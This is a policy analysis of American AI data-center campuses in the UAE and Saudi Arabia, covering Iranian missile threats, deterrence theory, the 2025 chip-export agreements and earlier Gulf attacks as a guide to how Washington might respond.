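# American AI compute in the Gulf states and its effect on deterrence

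## AI campuses, deterrence and the geography of the Gulf

In May 2025 the United States and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) announced a very large complex of AI data centers in Abu Dhabi. G42, an Emirati state-backed company, would build it, mainly for American users. Saudi Arabia has similar plans. Both it and the UAE face Iran across the Persian Gulf. Ynet's *Iran targets OpenAI's $30B UAE data center, threatens 'total destruction' in warning* puts the value of the first part of the Abu Dhabi project, Stargate UAE, at about $30 billion. The site is a short missile flight from the Iranian coast. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026, and Iranian drones soon damaged American-owned data centers in the region.

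Iran could destroy an American AI campus in the Gulf, or leave it standing and threaten to destroy it. Washington might feel bound to defend the campus, and the host government might have wanted it partly for that reason. Whether this makes an attack more or less likely depends on what the site contains, where it is, and what an attacker expects to happen afterwards.

### What an AI campus contains

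Compute is the processing capacity, mainly specialised chips in data centers, that developers use to train and run AI models. Training a model takes thousands of chips working on one calculation for weeks or months. These chips usually sit close together because they constantly exchange results. Inference is running a finished model for its users, and different sites can easily handle separate requests. Training at the frontier is harder to house than inference. *AI, the Gulf, and the US* (Soliman, 2026), a primer for the Middle East Institute in Washington, notes that it requires the most advanced chips, tightly coupled, with a large and steady supply of power, and that only a handful of firms and countries can combine these.

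An AI campus is a group of AI data centers on one site. The industry measures campuses by electrical capacity, in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW), because power limits how many chips can run. TechSpot's *Iran threatens OpenAI-backed Stargate AI data center* cites a Reuters figure of about 100,000 Nvidia chips for 200 MW. At that rate, a 1 GW campus would hold roughly 500,000 chips.

The chips are useless without power delivery, cooling and fiber links, which Atalan's paper *The Gulf's AI Strategy Needs Resiliency* counts as part of the physical base of cloud computing. He adds that Amazon's data centers have redundant power, water and telecommunications, but that their physical security was designed mainly to keep out intruders, not to stop drones. The links to customers abroad are also exposed, because undersea cables run through the Strait of Hormuz and the Red Sea. Doug Madory, an internet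 analyst, knew of no earlier case of both routes closing at once, according to Fortune's *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (2026).

If a strike destroyed an AI campus, its owner would lose computing capacity and time, even if its data and models were backed up elsewhere. A bank that keeps a second copy of its records in another country loses service only temporarily when a data center burns. An AI developer can likewise store copies of a model on several continents and save the state of a training run at intervals, so that engineers can resume it elsewhere. But to replace the chips, the owner would have to compete with other buyers for supply from the same few companies, then find a building with enough power to run them. The harm would depend on how much spare capacity the owner had in other places.

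Cloud companies protect ordinary customers by dividing a region into availability zones, separate groups of data centers that back each other up. This works well against a fire or a local power failure, but less well against an enemy who can strike every zone on the same night. A single giant training cluster may have no backup to switch to.

### Distances, weapons and bases

Bahrain is 124 miles (200 km) from Iran, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Bahrain* (2026). Measured on a map, Abu Dhabi is roughly 230 km from the nearest point of the Iranian mainland and Riyadh roughly 600 km. Iran also holds three small, disputed islands in the Gulf. The Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), which runs most of Iran's missile and drone forces, keeps fast boats and missiles on Abu Musa, the largest of the three, and has used them to harass shipping, according to PBS's *3 islands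 help control access to the Strait of Hormuz*.

Iran does not need its best weapons at these distances. *Missiles of Iran*, an inventory by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, lists short-range ballistic missiles that fly up to 800 km, medium-range ones that fly up to 2,000 km, land-attack cruise missiles with ranges from 700 km upwards, and Shahed attack drones with ranges of 1,000 to 2,500 km. Every class covers Bahrain and Abu Dhabi, and at least some weapons in each can reach Riyadh. Warning times are short; before the war, a senior American officer visiting the UAE put the reaction time for a ballistic missile aimed at the northern end of the Gulf at "single digit minutes", according to Crisis Group. Hasan Alhasan of the International Institute for Strategic Studies told DW that the Gulf states are much closer to Iran than Israel is and less heavily defended, which improves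 Iran's chances of a hit.

American forces are also close by. Fox News lists bases in Qatar, Bahrain, Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and the UAE, all within Iranian range. The Emirati base, Al Dhafra, is about 30 km south of Abu Dhabi and hosts some 1,200 personnel of a US Air Force wing, whose partners include an Army air defense battalion, according to The Week's *UAE's Al-Dhafra Air Base struck by Iran* (2026). A base brings interceptors to a nearby campus but also attracts attacks. Iranian strikes between February and June 2026 damaged the headquarters of the US naval base in Bahrain and at least a dozen other buildings there, and Washington considered moving some operations out of the Gulf, according to Iran International's *US weighs moving Persian Gulf operations to Israel after Iran strikes* (2026), which cites Wall Street Journal reporting. The strategist Albert Wohlstetter had already argued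 in *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1959) that the conditions for deterrence are especially stringent for forces based close to the enemy.

A campus in Texas is less exposed to Iranian missiles than one in the Gulf. Saboteurs and hackers could still attack it, but Iran has neither tested nor deployed a missile that can strike the United States, according to CSIS. That could change. The war has battered Iran's forces, yet its leaders appear to have concluded that deterrence must reach further and do more damage, according to Al-Monitor's *How war has shifted Iran's missile ambitions beyond the Middle East* (2026).

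### Denial, punishment and extended deterrence

Deterring someone means persuading them that they would lose more than they would gain by attacking. King Mallory's *New Challenges in Cross-Domain Deterrence*, a 2018 paper for the research organisation RAND, distinguishes deterrence by denial, which makes an attack likely to fail, from deterrence by punishment, which threatens retaliation. Mallory prefers denial wherever it is feasible, because the defender then controls the outcome and does not have to keep the opponent afraid.

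The UAE's air defenses are an example of deterrence by denial. They combine American THAAD and Patriot interceptors with Israeli, Russian, South Korean and domestic systems. Semafor's *The UAE shows defensive might and restraint* reports that three people died in the first two days of the war, when Iran launched more than 700 missiles and drones at the country. Buildings fared worse, according to the conflict monitor ACLED's *The Gulf's critical infrastructure presents a lasting vulnerability for Iran to exploit* (2026), which counted at least 172 attacks on non-military infrastructure in the six Gulf Arab monarchies between 28 February and 30 July. More than 70% of these attacks did damage, including 40 of 49 in the UAE and 8 of 27 in Saudi Arabia. Because ACLED counted incidents rather than individual missiles or drones, these figures overstate the odds of any one drone getting through,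 but incidents are probably the better unit for the owner of a large, fixed, fragile building. ACLED also reports that interceptor stocks shrank as the war went on, and that American forces reportedly let through some projectiles that did not threaten them.

A state that relies only on denial also tells Tehran, in effect, that Iran can do tremendous harm without suffering for it, according to Chatham House's *Should the Gulf Arab states join the war against Iran?* (2026). This explains the interest in punishment and in who would carry it out.

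The United States would obviously retaliate for an attack on a campus in Texas. Protecting one in Abu Dhabi depends on extended deterrence, meaning a state's threat to retaliate for attacks on an ally or on assets outside its own territory. In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, the economist Thomas Schelling observed that no one seems to doubt that American troops would defend California, while he had heard Frenchmen doubt that they would defend France. He proposed, as a first approximation, that threats to defend the homeland are credible even when unstated, while threats to fight abroad have to be made credible. Mallory records the usual view that a state is less likely to carry out an extended threat than a direct one. The Abu Dhabi campus is an awkward case even for extended deterrence, because the land and the builder are Emirati while the chips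 and most of the customers are American.

### Target, hostage, tripwire, leverage

A campus is a target if an adversary wants to destroy it for the sake of the damage. The Saudi oil facilities at Abqaiq and Khurais were such targets when Iran attacked them in 2019. The attack temporarily halted work at Abqaiq, which supplies 5 to 7% of the world's petroleum, according to CSIS.

A hostage is an asset that an adversary spares for now and threatens to destroy in order to influence its owner. This form of the idea is Schelling's. *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of his *Arms and Influence*, distinguishes brute force, which takes or destroys what it wants, from the power to hurt, which works on someone else's choices. His example was Genghis Khan, who marched captives in front of his army so that anyone who resisted would kill them first. "Hostages represent the power to hurt in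 its purest form", Schelling wrote. Such power works best when held in reserve. The victim must know which act will bring on the violence and believe that holding back will avert it. Elsewhere in the book, Schelling interpreted American nuclear strategy of 1962 in the same way, treating an enemy's living cities as hostages and a means of influence. Isegoria's *We are dealing with a process that is inherently frantic* (2026) reproduces the passage.

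In April 2026, the IRGC named Stargate UAE as a site it might strike if the United States carried out its threats against Iranian power plants (Tarre, 2026, *Iran threat puts Stargate UAE data centre in focus*). The warning implied that the IRGC would leave the site alone if Washington did not attack the plants.

A tripwire is an asset placed abroad so that an attack on it would draw its owner into the fight. Schelling's example was the garrison in West Berlin, some 7,000 Americans among 12,000 Allied troops, far too few to stop the Soviet army. "Bluntly, they can die", Schelling wrote, and in a way that guaranteed the action could not stop there. The garrison was an effective deterrent because Washington could not back down gracefully and because the western sector had clear boundaries, which left little room to argue about whether someone had crossed them. The commitment to Berlin as a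 whole was vaguer, so the Soviets could expect the West to interpret it leniently, and the Berlin Wall was built.

The political scientists Dan Reiter and Paul Poast argue that Schelling was wrong and that small deployments do not deter aggression, a case they discuss in War on the Rocks' *Tripped Up About Tripwires*. Even if Schelling was right about Berlin, a campus is a doubtful tripwire. Some Americans may work there, but a missile would mostly destroy equipment, and a government can choose to treat that as a commercial loss.

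Leverage is influence gained by controlling something another party needs, and here it may not involve Iran. In late 2025 Washington approved exports of advanced Nvidia chips to G42 and to Humain, the Saudi state-backed AI company, on condition that both met strict security and reporting requirements. This was American leverage over the Gulf, but the Gulf states can also have leverage over Washington. Mona Yacoubian and Sam Zabin describe the approvals in CSIS's *If Compute is the New Oil*. They expected a lopsided mutual dependence, with Washington relying on Gulf energy and capital to expand AI quickly and the Gulf states relying on American technology.

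The same campus can serve several of these roles at once. As a tripwire, it should restrain Tehran, which would fear bringing the United States into a war, but as a hostage it should also restrain Washington, which would fear losing the campus.

### A rule for the attacker's choice

A simple rule helps to keep these effects apart. Suppose an attacker compares a strike with doing nothing, and counts doing nothing as zero. It strikes when

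*s* × *V* > *r* × *C*

where *s* is the chance that the strike succeeds, *V* the value to the attacker of the damage, *r* the chance of retaliation and *C* the cost of that retaliation. The overview article *Deterrence theory* gives the same comparison from the defender's side. All four terms are the attacker's own beliefs, which may be wrong. The rule ignores the price of the weapon, which for a drone is small.

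The numbers below are invented. They show how the rule works and are not estimates of anything.

| Term | Campus in Texas | Same campus in Abu Dhabi |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success (*s*) | 0.02 | 0.7 |
| Value of the damage (*V*) | 10 | 10 |
| Expected gain (*s* × *V*) | 0.2 | 7 |
| Chance of retaliation (*r*) | 0.95 | 0.5 |
| Cost of retaliation (*C*) | 40 | 12 |
| Expected cost (*r* × *C*) | 38 | 6 |

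The attacker expects to lose far more than it gains from a strike in Texas, but in Abu Dhabi the gain of 7 exceeds the loss of 6, so it strikes. *V* is the same in both places because the chips are the same. The other three terms differ: the attacker's weapons can reach Abu Dhabi, retaliation is less certain because the deterrence is extended, and it would probably be milder because an attack on a partner's territory is a lesser provocation than one on American soil.

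Denial and punishment change different parts of the rule. *Modeling Deterrence by Denial and by Punishment* (Nakao 2019) treats denial as raising the odds of defeating an attack and punishment as raising the attack's cost to the aggressor. If better air defense cuts *s* from 0.7 to 0.5, the expected gain falls to 5 and the attacker holds off. If a firmer American promise raises *r* from 0.5 to 0.6, the expected cost rises to 7.2 and the attacker also holds off. Small changes reverse the decision in the Abu Dhabi case because the invented numbers are close together, whereas no plausible change would reverse it in the Texas case.

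A campus that works as a tripwire raises *r*. If the campus serves as a hostage, the model needs an extra term, because an attacker who destroys the campus can no longer threaten it. If that threat is worth 2, the attacker loses 6 + 2 = 8 by striking and gains only 7, so it leaves the campus standing. American dependence on the site can strengthen or weaken deterrence, because it gives Washington more reason to retaliate and Iran more to gain from a strike. If *V* rises to 15 and *r* to 0.8, the attacker gains 10.5 and loses 9.6, so it still strikes despite the higher *r*.

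War changes the calculation again, because the only retaliation that counts is what the defender would not have done anyway. If American aircraft are already bombing Iran, an Iranian strike on a data center might bring additional harm of 4 instead of 12, and the expected harm to Iran drops from 6 to 2. Mallory makes the related point that it is difficult to use punishment to influence an aggressor with nothing left to lose. By August 2026, ACLED judged that Iran saw its conflict with the United States as a struggle for survival.

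## 2025: what the United States agreed with the UAE and Saudi Arabia

### The Diffusion Rule and its end

When 2025 began, American policy was to keep the most powerful AI data centers at home. On 13 January the outgoing Biden administration announced the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have limited how many advanced AI chips most countries could buy. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) explains that the administration wanted the world to use American AI, but thought it essential that "we do not offshore this critical technology".

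Eighteen close allies could buy unlimited chips, but the UAE and Saudi Arabia were not among them. Each could import the equivalent of 50,000 advanced graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI work, or 100,000 if it aligned its export controls with Washington's. Two exceptions allowed more. A local company that met American security standards could apply to buy up to 320,000 GPUs over two years, and a trusted company from the United States or a close ally could place up to 7% of its worldwide AI capacity in any one country outside that group. A cloud company with a million GPUs could therefore have put 70,000 in Abu Dhabi, enough for a big data center but not the company's main one. The White House stated that the limits would keep frontier training in the United States.

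The Commerce Department withdrew the AI Diffusion Rule on 13 May 2025, the day President Trump landed in Riyadh and two days before companies had to start complying. Its officials objected that the rule would burden companies and reduce dozens of friendly countries to second-tier status, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025). They promised a replacement. The withdrawal removed the rule's caps, but older rules still required Washington's permission for every sale of advanced chips to the UAE and Saudi Arabia, according to Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026). American officials could therefore still block any shipment and use that power to bargain.

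### The campus in Abu Dhabi

Trump and the Emirati president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed, unveiled the UAE-US AI Campus on 15 May. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) is the main public account of the terms. G42 would build 5 GW of data centers on 10 square miles (26 km²), and American companies would operate them. Only US hyperscalers (the largest cloud companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google) and other approved cloud providers could use the compute, and the two governments would tighten identity checks on those providers' customers. Nuclear, solar and gas plants would supply the power.

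The department also stressed that the operators could serve nearly half the world's population, who live within 3,200 km, with little delay. This suggests the site is meant largely for inference, because delay matters to users waiting for an answer but hardly affects training. Inference is also easier than training to move elsewhere after an attack.

In return, the UAE committed to invest in, build or finance American data centers "at least as large and as powerful" as those in the UAE, and to align its national security regulations with American ones, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures $200 Billion in New U.S.-UAE Deals* (2025). The matching investment was part of a ten-year, $1.4 trillion Emirati plan. The American data centers would also limit the strategic damage from losing the UAE campus, because an equal amount of compute would be out of Iran's reach.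 But the White House gave no timetable for building them, and the Gulf data centers could come first.

Sources told Reuters that the UAE might import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, the best-known figure in the deal. KSL's *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China*, which carries the story, notes that neither the White House nor the Commerce Department mentioned the figure. SemiAnalysis' *AI Arrives in the Middle East* reported that G42 would keep 20% of the chips for its own use. By July, American officials were discussing whether to cut off G42's direct access to that share, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in IEEE ComSoc's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center* (2025).

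Stargate UAE, the 1 GW first phase, followed a week after the ceremony. According to mohamedbinzayed.ae's *Global tech alliance launches Stargate UAE* (2025), G42 would build it, OpenAI and the American cloud company Oracle would operate it, Nvidia would supply GB300 systems, and Cisco would provide network security. The Japanese investment group SoftBank also joined. The partners expected the first 200 MW to start operating in 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* presented the project as the first of a series in which the company would help friendly governments build AI capacity, in coordination with Washington. The UAE would also invest in OpenAI's Stargate data centers in the United States.

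### Saudi Arabia's projects

Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, the Public Investment Fund, owns Humain. The company aims to supply 6% of the world's AI computing power by 2034, which would put Saudi Arabia third behind the United States and China, according to Fortune (2025). Phenomenal World's *Nvidia in the Gulf* (2026) gives the target as 6.6 GW, more than the whole Abu Dhabi campus.

Humain has no single site as large as Abu Dhabi's, and its projects depend on separate deals with American companies. In May 2025 it arranged to buy 18,000 GB300 chips from Nvidia, and in November it raised the figure to as many as 600,000 over three years, some of them for data centers in the United States. AMD, Nvidia's main rival, agreed to build 500 MW of computing capacity with Humain over five years, again partly in the United States. The journalist Jennifer Aguinaldo reported that AMD's chief executive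 had also accompanied Trump to the Gulf.

Two of the November projects are more clearly Saudi. Elon Musk's company xAI would develop a site of at least 500 MW with Humain to train and run future versions of its Grok models, according to *HUMAIN Expands Strategic Partnership with NVIDIA*. Argaam's *xAI, NVIDIA, HUMAIN to build 500- MW data center in Saudi Arabia* (2025) reported that Musk put the first phase at only 50 MW. Amazon planned an "AI Zone" in Riyadh with up to 150,000 AI chips, including some of its own design, on top of a plan from May to invest more than $5 billion with Humain, according to Amazon's *AWS and HUMAIN Expand Partnership with NVIDIA AI Infrastructure* (2025). Like xAI, Amazon expects to do training as well as inference there. If they do, a strike on Riyadh could interrupt the development of an American model as well as slow service for customers in the region.

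The US and Saudi governments signed their own agreement in the same week, during Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman's visit to Washington. Their Strategic AI Partnership covers the supply of advanced chips, AI infrastructure and investment in both directions. In a joint statement published in Asharq Al-Awsat's *Saudi Arabia, US Sign Strategic Artificial Intelligence Partnership*, the foreign ministers said the kingdom brings land, energy and location, and the United States brings its technology.

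### What Washington approved and what the builders finished

Washington took six months to approve large chip sales to the two state-backed companies, G42 and Humain. In November 2025 the U.S. Department of Commerce authorised each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s, according to its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. The Bureau of Industry and Security would monitor compliance with security and reporting conditions, which the statement does not specify.

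These quantities were small compared with the 100,000 chips a year that G42 had sought, according to Just Security. The delay arose partly because Commerce officials reportedly withheld approval until they had pressed the UAE to fulfill its investment pledges, and partly because others in Washington worried about Emirati ties to China and G42's reported links with Huawei, the Chinese technology company. The veto therefore worked as leverage, at least for a while, but the United States later gave most of it up for the UAE in the July 2026 export rule.

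Deliveries were even slower. In December 2025, Humain received some Blackwell chips, the Nvidia generation that includes the GB300. According to the UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*, the Emirati ambassador in Washington confirmed in May 2026 that a first batch had reached the UAE, but he didn't say how many chips it contained.

Stargate UAE and the Humain campuses were still under construction in the spring of 2026, according to Latitude Media. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, an entry in the research group's directory of large data centers, still listed the site as under construction on 23 November 2026. Using satellite images, company statements and chip supply, the group projected 200 MW, in two buildings, for December 2026 and the full 1 GW for early 2028. But it had seen no sign of construction beyond the first 200 MW in images up to November 2025. The embassy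 is more optimistic and expects 500 MW of the wider campus in 2026.

The attacker's rule from the previous section depends on *V*, the value of the damage, and in early 2026 Abu Dhabi had much less to damage than the announcements implied. It did not have a gigawatt of working compute, so an Iranian strike could have wrecked only two unfinished buildings and perhaps some chips.

### How many chips a gigawatt holds

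Just Security estimates that 35,000 Blackwell chips fill a 100 MW data center, or about 2.9 kW per chip. Other published counts imply less power per chip. The Reuters figure of 100,000 chips for 200 MW, which also appears in The Times of Israel's *Stargate UAE AI datacenter to begin operation in 2026*, works out to 2 kW each. Lennart Heim of RAND arrived at the same ratio when he wrote that 5 GW would support up to 2.5 million of Nvidia's B200 chips, as Combs (2025) reported in *UAE chip deal*. IEEE ComSoc's figure of roughly a million top-end GPUs per gigawatt works out to about 1 kW each.

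| Power | Chips at 2.9 kW each | Chips at 2 kW each | Chips at 1 kW each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 MW | 35,000 | 50,000 | 100,000 |
| 200 MW | 70,000 | 100,000 | 200,000 |
| 1 GW | 350,000 | 500,000 | 1 million |
| 5 GW | 1.75 million | 2.5 million | 5 million |

The last column is too high for this site. A GB300's GPU alone can draw about 1.4 kW, and its share of the ordinary processors, memory and network equipment brings that to about 2 kW. Cooling and losses in power conversion take more, especially in a hot climate, and builders leave a margin. The first two columns may therefore both be right, depending on whether "200 MW" means power for the computers alone (2 kW per GPU) or for the whole building (2.9 kW). Announcements rarely specify which. As a rough check, the 18,000 GB300s in Humain's first cluster would need about 51 MW at 2.9 kW each, almost exactly Musk's figure for the first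 phase of the xAI project.

Epoch AI gives a figure of 253,000 H100-equivalents for the first 200 MW, meaning the number of H100s, an older Nvidia chip, that would do the same work. One GB300 does the work of about two and a half H100s, so this comes to about 100,000 GB300s, which agrees with the middle column. For the full gigawatt, Epoch projects about 2 million H100-equivalents. That is eight times the compute for five times the power, so the later buildings would evidently hold better chips.

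The 35,000 chips approved for G42 in November would fill between a third and a half of Stargate UAE's first 200 MW, and at most 2% of the full 5 GW campus. Even the reported 500,000 chips a year would take three and a half to five years to fill the campus if all of them went to Abu Dhabi. American operators can bring in chips under their own licenses, so G42's allowance does not cap the site's total. Still, treating the 5 GW campus as an existing military prize greatly overstates what is there.

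### Who owns the campus and who could switch it off

G42 is building the Abu Dhabi campus on Emirati land. Epoch AI thinks it likely that G42 also owns the chips in Stargate UAE and that OpenAI uses them. OpenAI owns the models. If so, an Iranian attack on the campus would destroy Emirati property, and the United States would lose the use of the compute and whatever OpenAI had paid in advance.

Emirati ownership of the chips would further weaken the campus as a tripwire, because Washington could describe a strike as an attack on a partner's property. Neither Amazon nor Humain specified who would own the chips in the Riyadh zone. The companies announced that they would provide, deploy and manage them together, though Humain said in its own release that Amazon would handle deployment and management.

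Several parties could shut down such a site without using force. The Emirati government controls the land, roads and electricity, so it could close the campus within hours, but it could not run OpenAI's models if OpenAI objected. As operators, OpenAI and Oracle could halt the work and delete the models from abroad. The hardware would remain in Emirati possession, however, and G42 could load a different model onto it. The US government could refuse further chips or order American companies to stop operating and servicing the site, but it has no obvious way to take back chips already shipped.

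Washington may be able to see how the chips are used. G42 is testing what it calls a common operating picture, which records the work done on American chips in the UAE and lets American partners check in real time that no unauthorised customer is using them. The UAE Embassy describes tracking and verification but mentions no way for American officials to disable a chip, so they could detect misuse but would have to rely on pressure to end it.

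Shared control of the site gives each side leverage. The UAE could interrupt a service that American companies had sold to their customers. The Americans could withhold new chips until the expensive site became obsolete. That would be slow, but hard for the UAE to counter, because nobody else sells equivalent hardware at that scale. Iran has no share of the control and can affect the site only by cyberattack or force.

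### Why build in the Gulf

Cheap electricity is a fairly weak reason to put AI chips within range of Iran. Industrial electricity in the UAE and Saudi Arabia costs five to six cents per kilowatt-hour, about half the American rate, according to Latitude Media. Running 1 GW all year takes 8.76 billion kilowatt-hours, so the saving would be about $480 million a year. That is little more than 1% of the $37.9 billion that Epoch AI estimates as the capital cost of Stargate UAE's full gigawatt.

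The need for enough electricity is a better reason to build in the Gulf. According to a report for the Middle East Institute, the United States cannot expand its own supply fast enough for AI and must build both at home and in the Gulf. The six Gulf monarchies hold about a fifth of the world's natural gas and four of the ten largest sovereign wealth funds. Under the matching pledge, Emirati funds would also pay for new capacity in the United States, which helps to explain why an administration with an "America First" policy agreed to the largest AI campus outside the country.

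The Gulf's reputation for building quickly has less support. A model by two Just Security contributors suggests that before the war, developers needed about 22 months to connect a 100 MW data center in the UAE, compared with two years in the United States. That lead is small, and wartime delays can easily erase it.

The remaining reason is China. Huawei opened a data center in Riyadh in 2023, and the UAE had used Huawei chips until the Biden administration persuaded G42 to remove them, according to Phenomenal World. According to the Middle East Institute report, China cannot yet supply advanced chips abroad by the gigawatt but may manage it within a few years, so Washington should tie the Gulf to American technology now. CSET's *U.S. AI Statecraft* quotes Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, on the general aim: "We want the entire world to be running on an American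 artificial intelligence stack". The stack means American chips, cloud services and models together.

This is a serious argument, and it does not depend on the price of power. But it supports selling American compute to the Gulf states for use by them and their neighbours. It gives much less reason to train American frontier models there, as xAI plans to do, because that training could stay in Texas without leaving any market to Huawei.

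### Which risks the agreements covered

The debate in Washington in 2025 was mostly about China getting the chips. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, thought a security agreement and inspections could easily prevent smuggling because AI hardware is bulky and "not like diamonds smuggled in a briefcase" (The National, 2025). Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, feared that the deal would undermine efforts to build AI in America.

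Together, the public terms closely match these concerns, covering smuggling, theft and remote use by Chinese customers. According to the Commerce Department, the Abu Dhabi deal will include customer checks and measures against diversion, the resale or transfer of chips to forbidden buyers. The UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation* (2025) adds "robust US security standards" and a joint working group to monitor progress. G42 had also accepted binding rules on cybersecurity, export controls and data protection in 2024, when Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the company. The Saudi terms were meant to protect American technology from "foreign influence", according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Solidifies Economic and Defense Partnership* (2025).

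None of these statements mentions a military attack on a data center, or says who would defend the sites from missiles or drones or who would bear the loss. The closest is the Saudi joint statement, which refers to deepening "shared security commitments" in a sentence on economic security. The United States and Saudi Arabia signed a defense agreement the same week, but the White House listed it under a separate heading and did not connect it to the AI memorandum.

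The National (2025) quoted a warning that moving data centers to "another conflict-prone region" would be "a major unforced error" that would be hard to reverse. The newspaper replied that the UAE had addressed this with its $1.4 trillion investment pledge. The pledge answers the complaint that America was giving away its data centers, but it does not protect them from missiles.

The governments published summaries of what they agreed, and they may also have reached a private understanding about defending the campus. Such an understanding would help if the site came under attack, but it would do little to deter Iran, which would not know about it. Schelling's point that a state has to make its threats to fight abroad credible applies here. Washington had announced in detail how it would keep Chinese customers out of the campus, but it had not said publicly how it would respond to an Iranian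 attack on the site.

On 14 January 2026 the UAE signed the next agreement, the Pax Silica declaration. Pax Silica is the State Department's main initiative on economic security and covers AI supply chains, from critical minerals to chips and data centers. Qatar also joined. In the UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *UAE and US Deepen AI and Technology Partnership at Pax Silica Summit*, an Emirati official later called it a practical framework for investment and shared projects. Neither the ministry nor the UAE Embassy mentions any duty to defend a member's infrastructure. The embassy's list of fellow signatories includes Japan, South Korea, Britain and Israel, which had fought a twelve-day war with Iran in June 2025.

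## 2019 to February 2026: whether hosting American compute would protect the Gulf or expose it

The AI agreements did not mention defending the campuses, so in early 2026 the best guide to how Washington would react to an attack was its reaction to earlier ones. Saudi Arabia, the UAE and Qatar had each come under missile or drone attack since 2019, and all three had close military ties with the United States.

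### Three attacks and the American response

On 14 September 2019, drones and cruise missiles hit the Saudi oil plants at Abqaiq and Khurais. Jesse Marks, in *What the Iran War Means for Gulf AI Ambitions*, puts the loss at 5.7 million barrels a day, about half of the kingdom's output. The Houthis, a Yemeni movement that Iran arms, claimed the attack. Washington and Riyadh blamed Iran itself, and UN experts later judged that the Houthis had probably not launched it. President Trump said the United States was "locked and loaded", but he told reporters that the attack was on Saudi Arabia, not America. His administration sanctioned Iran's central bank and committed about 3,000 extra troops to the kingdom, along with air defenses and fighter aircraft, but it did not bomb Iran.

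On 17 January 2022, Houthi drones and missiles hit a fuel depot in Abu Dhabi and a construction site at the city's airport, killing three workers. A week later the Houthis fired two ballistic missiles at Al Dhafra air base, and American and Emirati crews fired Patriot interceptors to stop them. The Houthis claimed both attacks. The Biden administration sent a destroyer and F-22 fighters but left the retaliation to the Emirati and Saudi air forces. Emirati leaders thought even this help came slowly, and Secretary of State Antony Blinken reportedly apologised for the delay.

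In June 2025 Iran openly fired 14 missiles at Al Udeid, an American base in Qatar, the day after American bombers struck three Iranian nuclear sites. Iran gave warning, and the Americans had already moved most of their aircraft away. The defenders shot down all but one of the missiles, and nobody died. Trump thanked Iran for the early notice and within hours announced a ceasefire between Iran and Israel.

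After the first two attacks Washington sent more defenses, and after the third it did nothing further. It did not retaliate with bombs or missiles in any of the three cases. This does not prove that American protection was worthless, since attacks that Iran considered and abandoned have left no public record. But the Gulf states evidently wanted something besides American protection. The UAE sent its ambassador back to Tehran in 2022, and Saudi Arabia restored relations with Iran in 2023 in a deal that China brokered.

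### The insurance argument

Steven Cook, a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, argued on 23 February 2026, five days before the war, that AI would give the Gulf states the protection they wanted. He called AI "the mother of all insurance policies" in a Foreign Policy column, which QOSHE reproduces as *For the Gulf States, Investment in AI Is Partly About U.S. Protection* (2026). Cook accepted that Saudi Arabia, the UAE and Qatar had ordinary economic reasons to invest in AI, but thought they also wanted to become so important to American technology companies that Washington would have to defend them, with or without a treaty.

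Cook's precedent was Al Udeid. Qatar built the base in the mid-1990s to attract American forces. Its new emir had just overthrown his father and put down an attempt to reverse the coup, and Qatar had fought a deadly border clash with Saudi Arabia a few years earlier. The Americans moved in after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and by 2003 they had shifted most of their forces in Saudi Arabia to Qatar. Cook argued that neither angry relatives nor neighboring states would threaten the emir while thousands of American troops lived there. The record since then is fairly good, but not perfect. Four Arab states blockaded Qatar in 2017, but none invaded.

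Applied to AI, the argument has four steps:

1. American companies put chips, money and customers into the Gulf.
2. Washington comes to need what they have built, because it is competing with China.
3. That need makes an American promise to defend the host believable, even if nobody has written the promise down.
4. Iran expects retaliation and holds back.

The first step had only begun. Microsoft had committed $15.2 billion in the UAE and Amazon $5.3 billion in Saudi Arabia, according to Responsible Statecraft. But most of the announced compute did not yet exist in February 2026, and a promised data center gives Washington little to defend. Even on Cook's reasoning, hosting American compute could not yet give the Gulf states much protection.

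The second step is weaker than it looks, because the United States had needed Gulf oil for decades and still did not strike back after the 2019 attack, which raised the price of oil by almost 15% in a day. In 1980 President Carter had declared that the United States would use force to stop any outside power from gaining control of the Persian Gulf, though he had in mind a Soviet advance rather than a raid on two oil plants. To protect the Gulf better than oil did, compute there would have to be harder to replace than half of Saudi Arabia's oil output.

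For most purposes the campus is probably easier to replace, especially if the UAE keeps its pledge to match it with data centers in the United States. This creates a trade-off for Abu Dhabi, because the more backup capacity Washington has at home, the less reason it has to fight for the campus. Cook's best reply would be that AI matters more to American leaders than its present uses suggest, because they believe they are in a race with China in which second place is worth little. He may be right about what they believe, but that belief would justify defending the largest training clusters more than a site used mostly to answer users' questions.

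### Whether machines can act as a tripwire

The third step depends on whether an attack on equipment would commit the United States to fight, as an attack on its soldiers would. Two incidents suggest that it would not.

In June 2019 Iran shot down an American surveillance drone worth more than $100 million near the Strait of Hormuz. Trump approved strikes on Iranian radar and missile sites, then called them off at the last minute, saying that killing an estimated 150 people would not be proportionate to the loss of an unmanned drone. In January 2024 an Iranian-backed militia flew a far cheaper drone into an American outpost in Jordan and killed three soldiers. Within a week, the United States had hit more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria.

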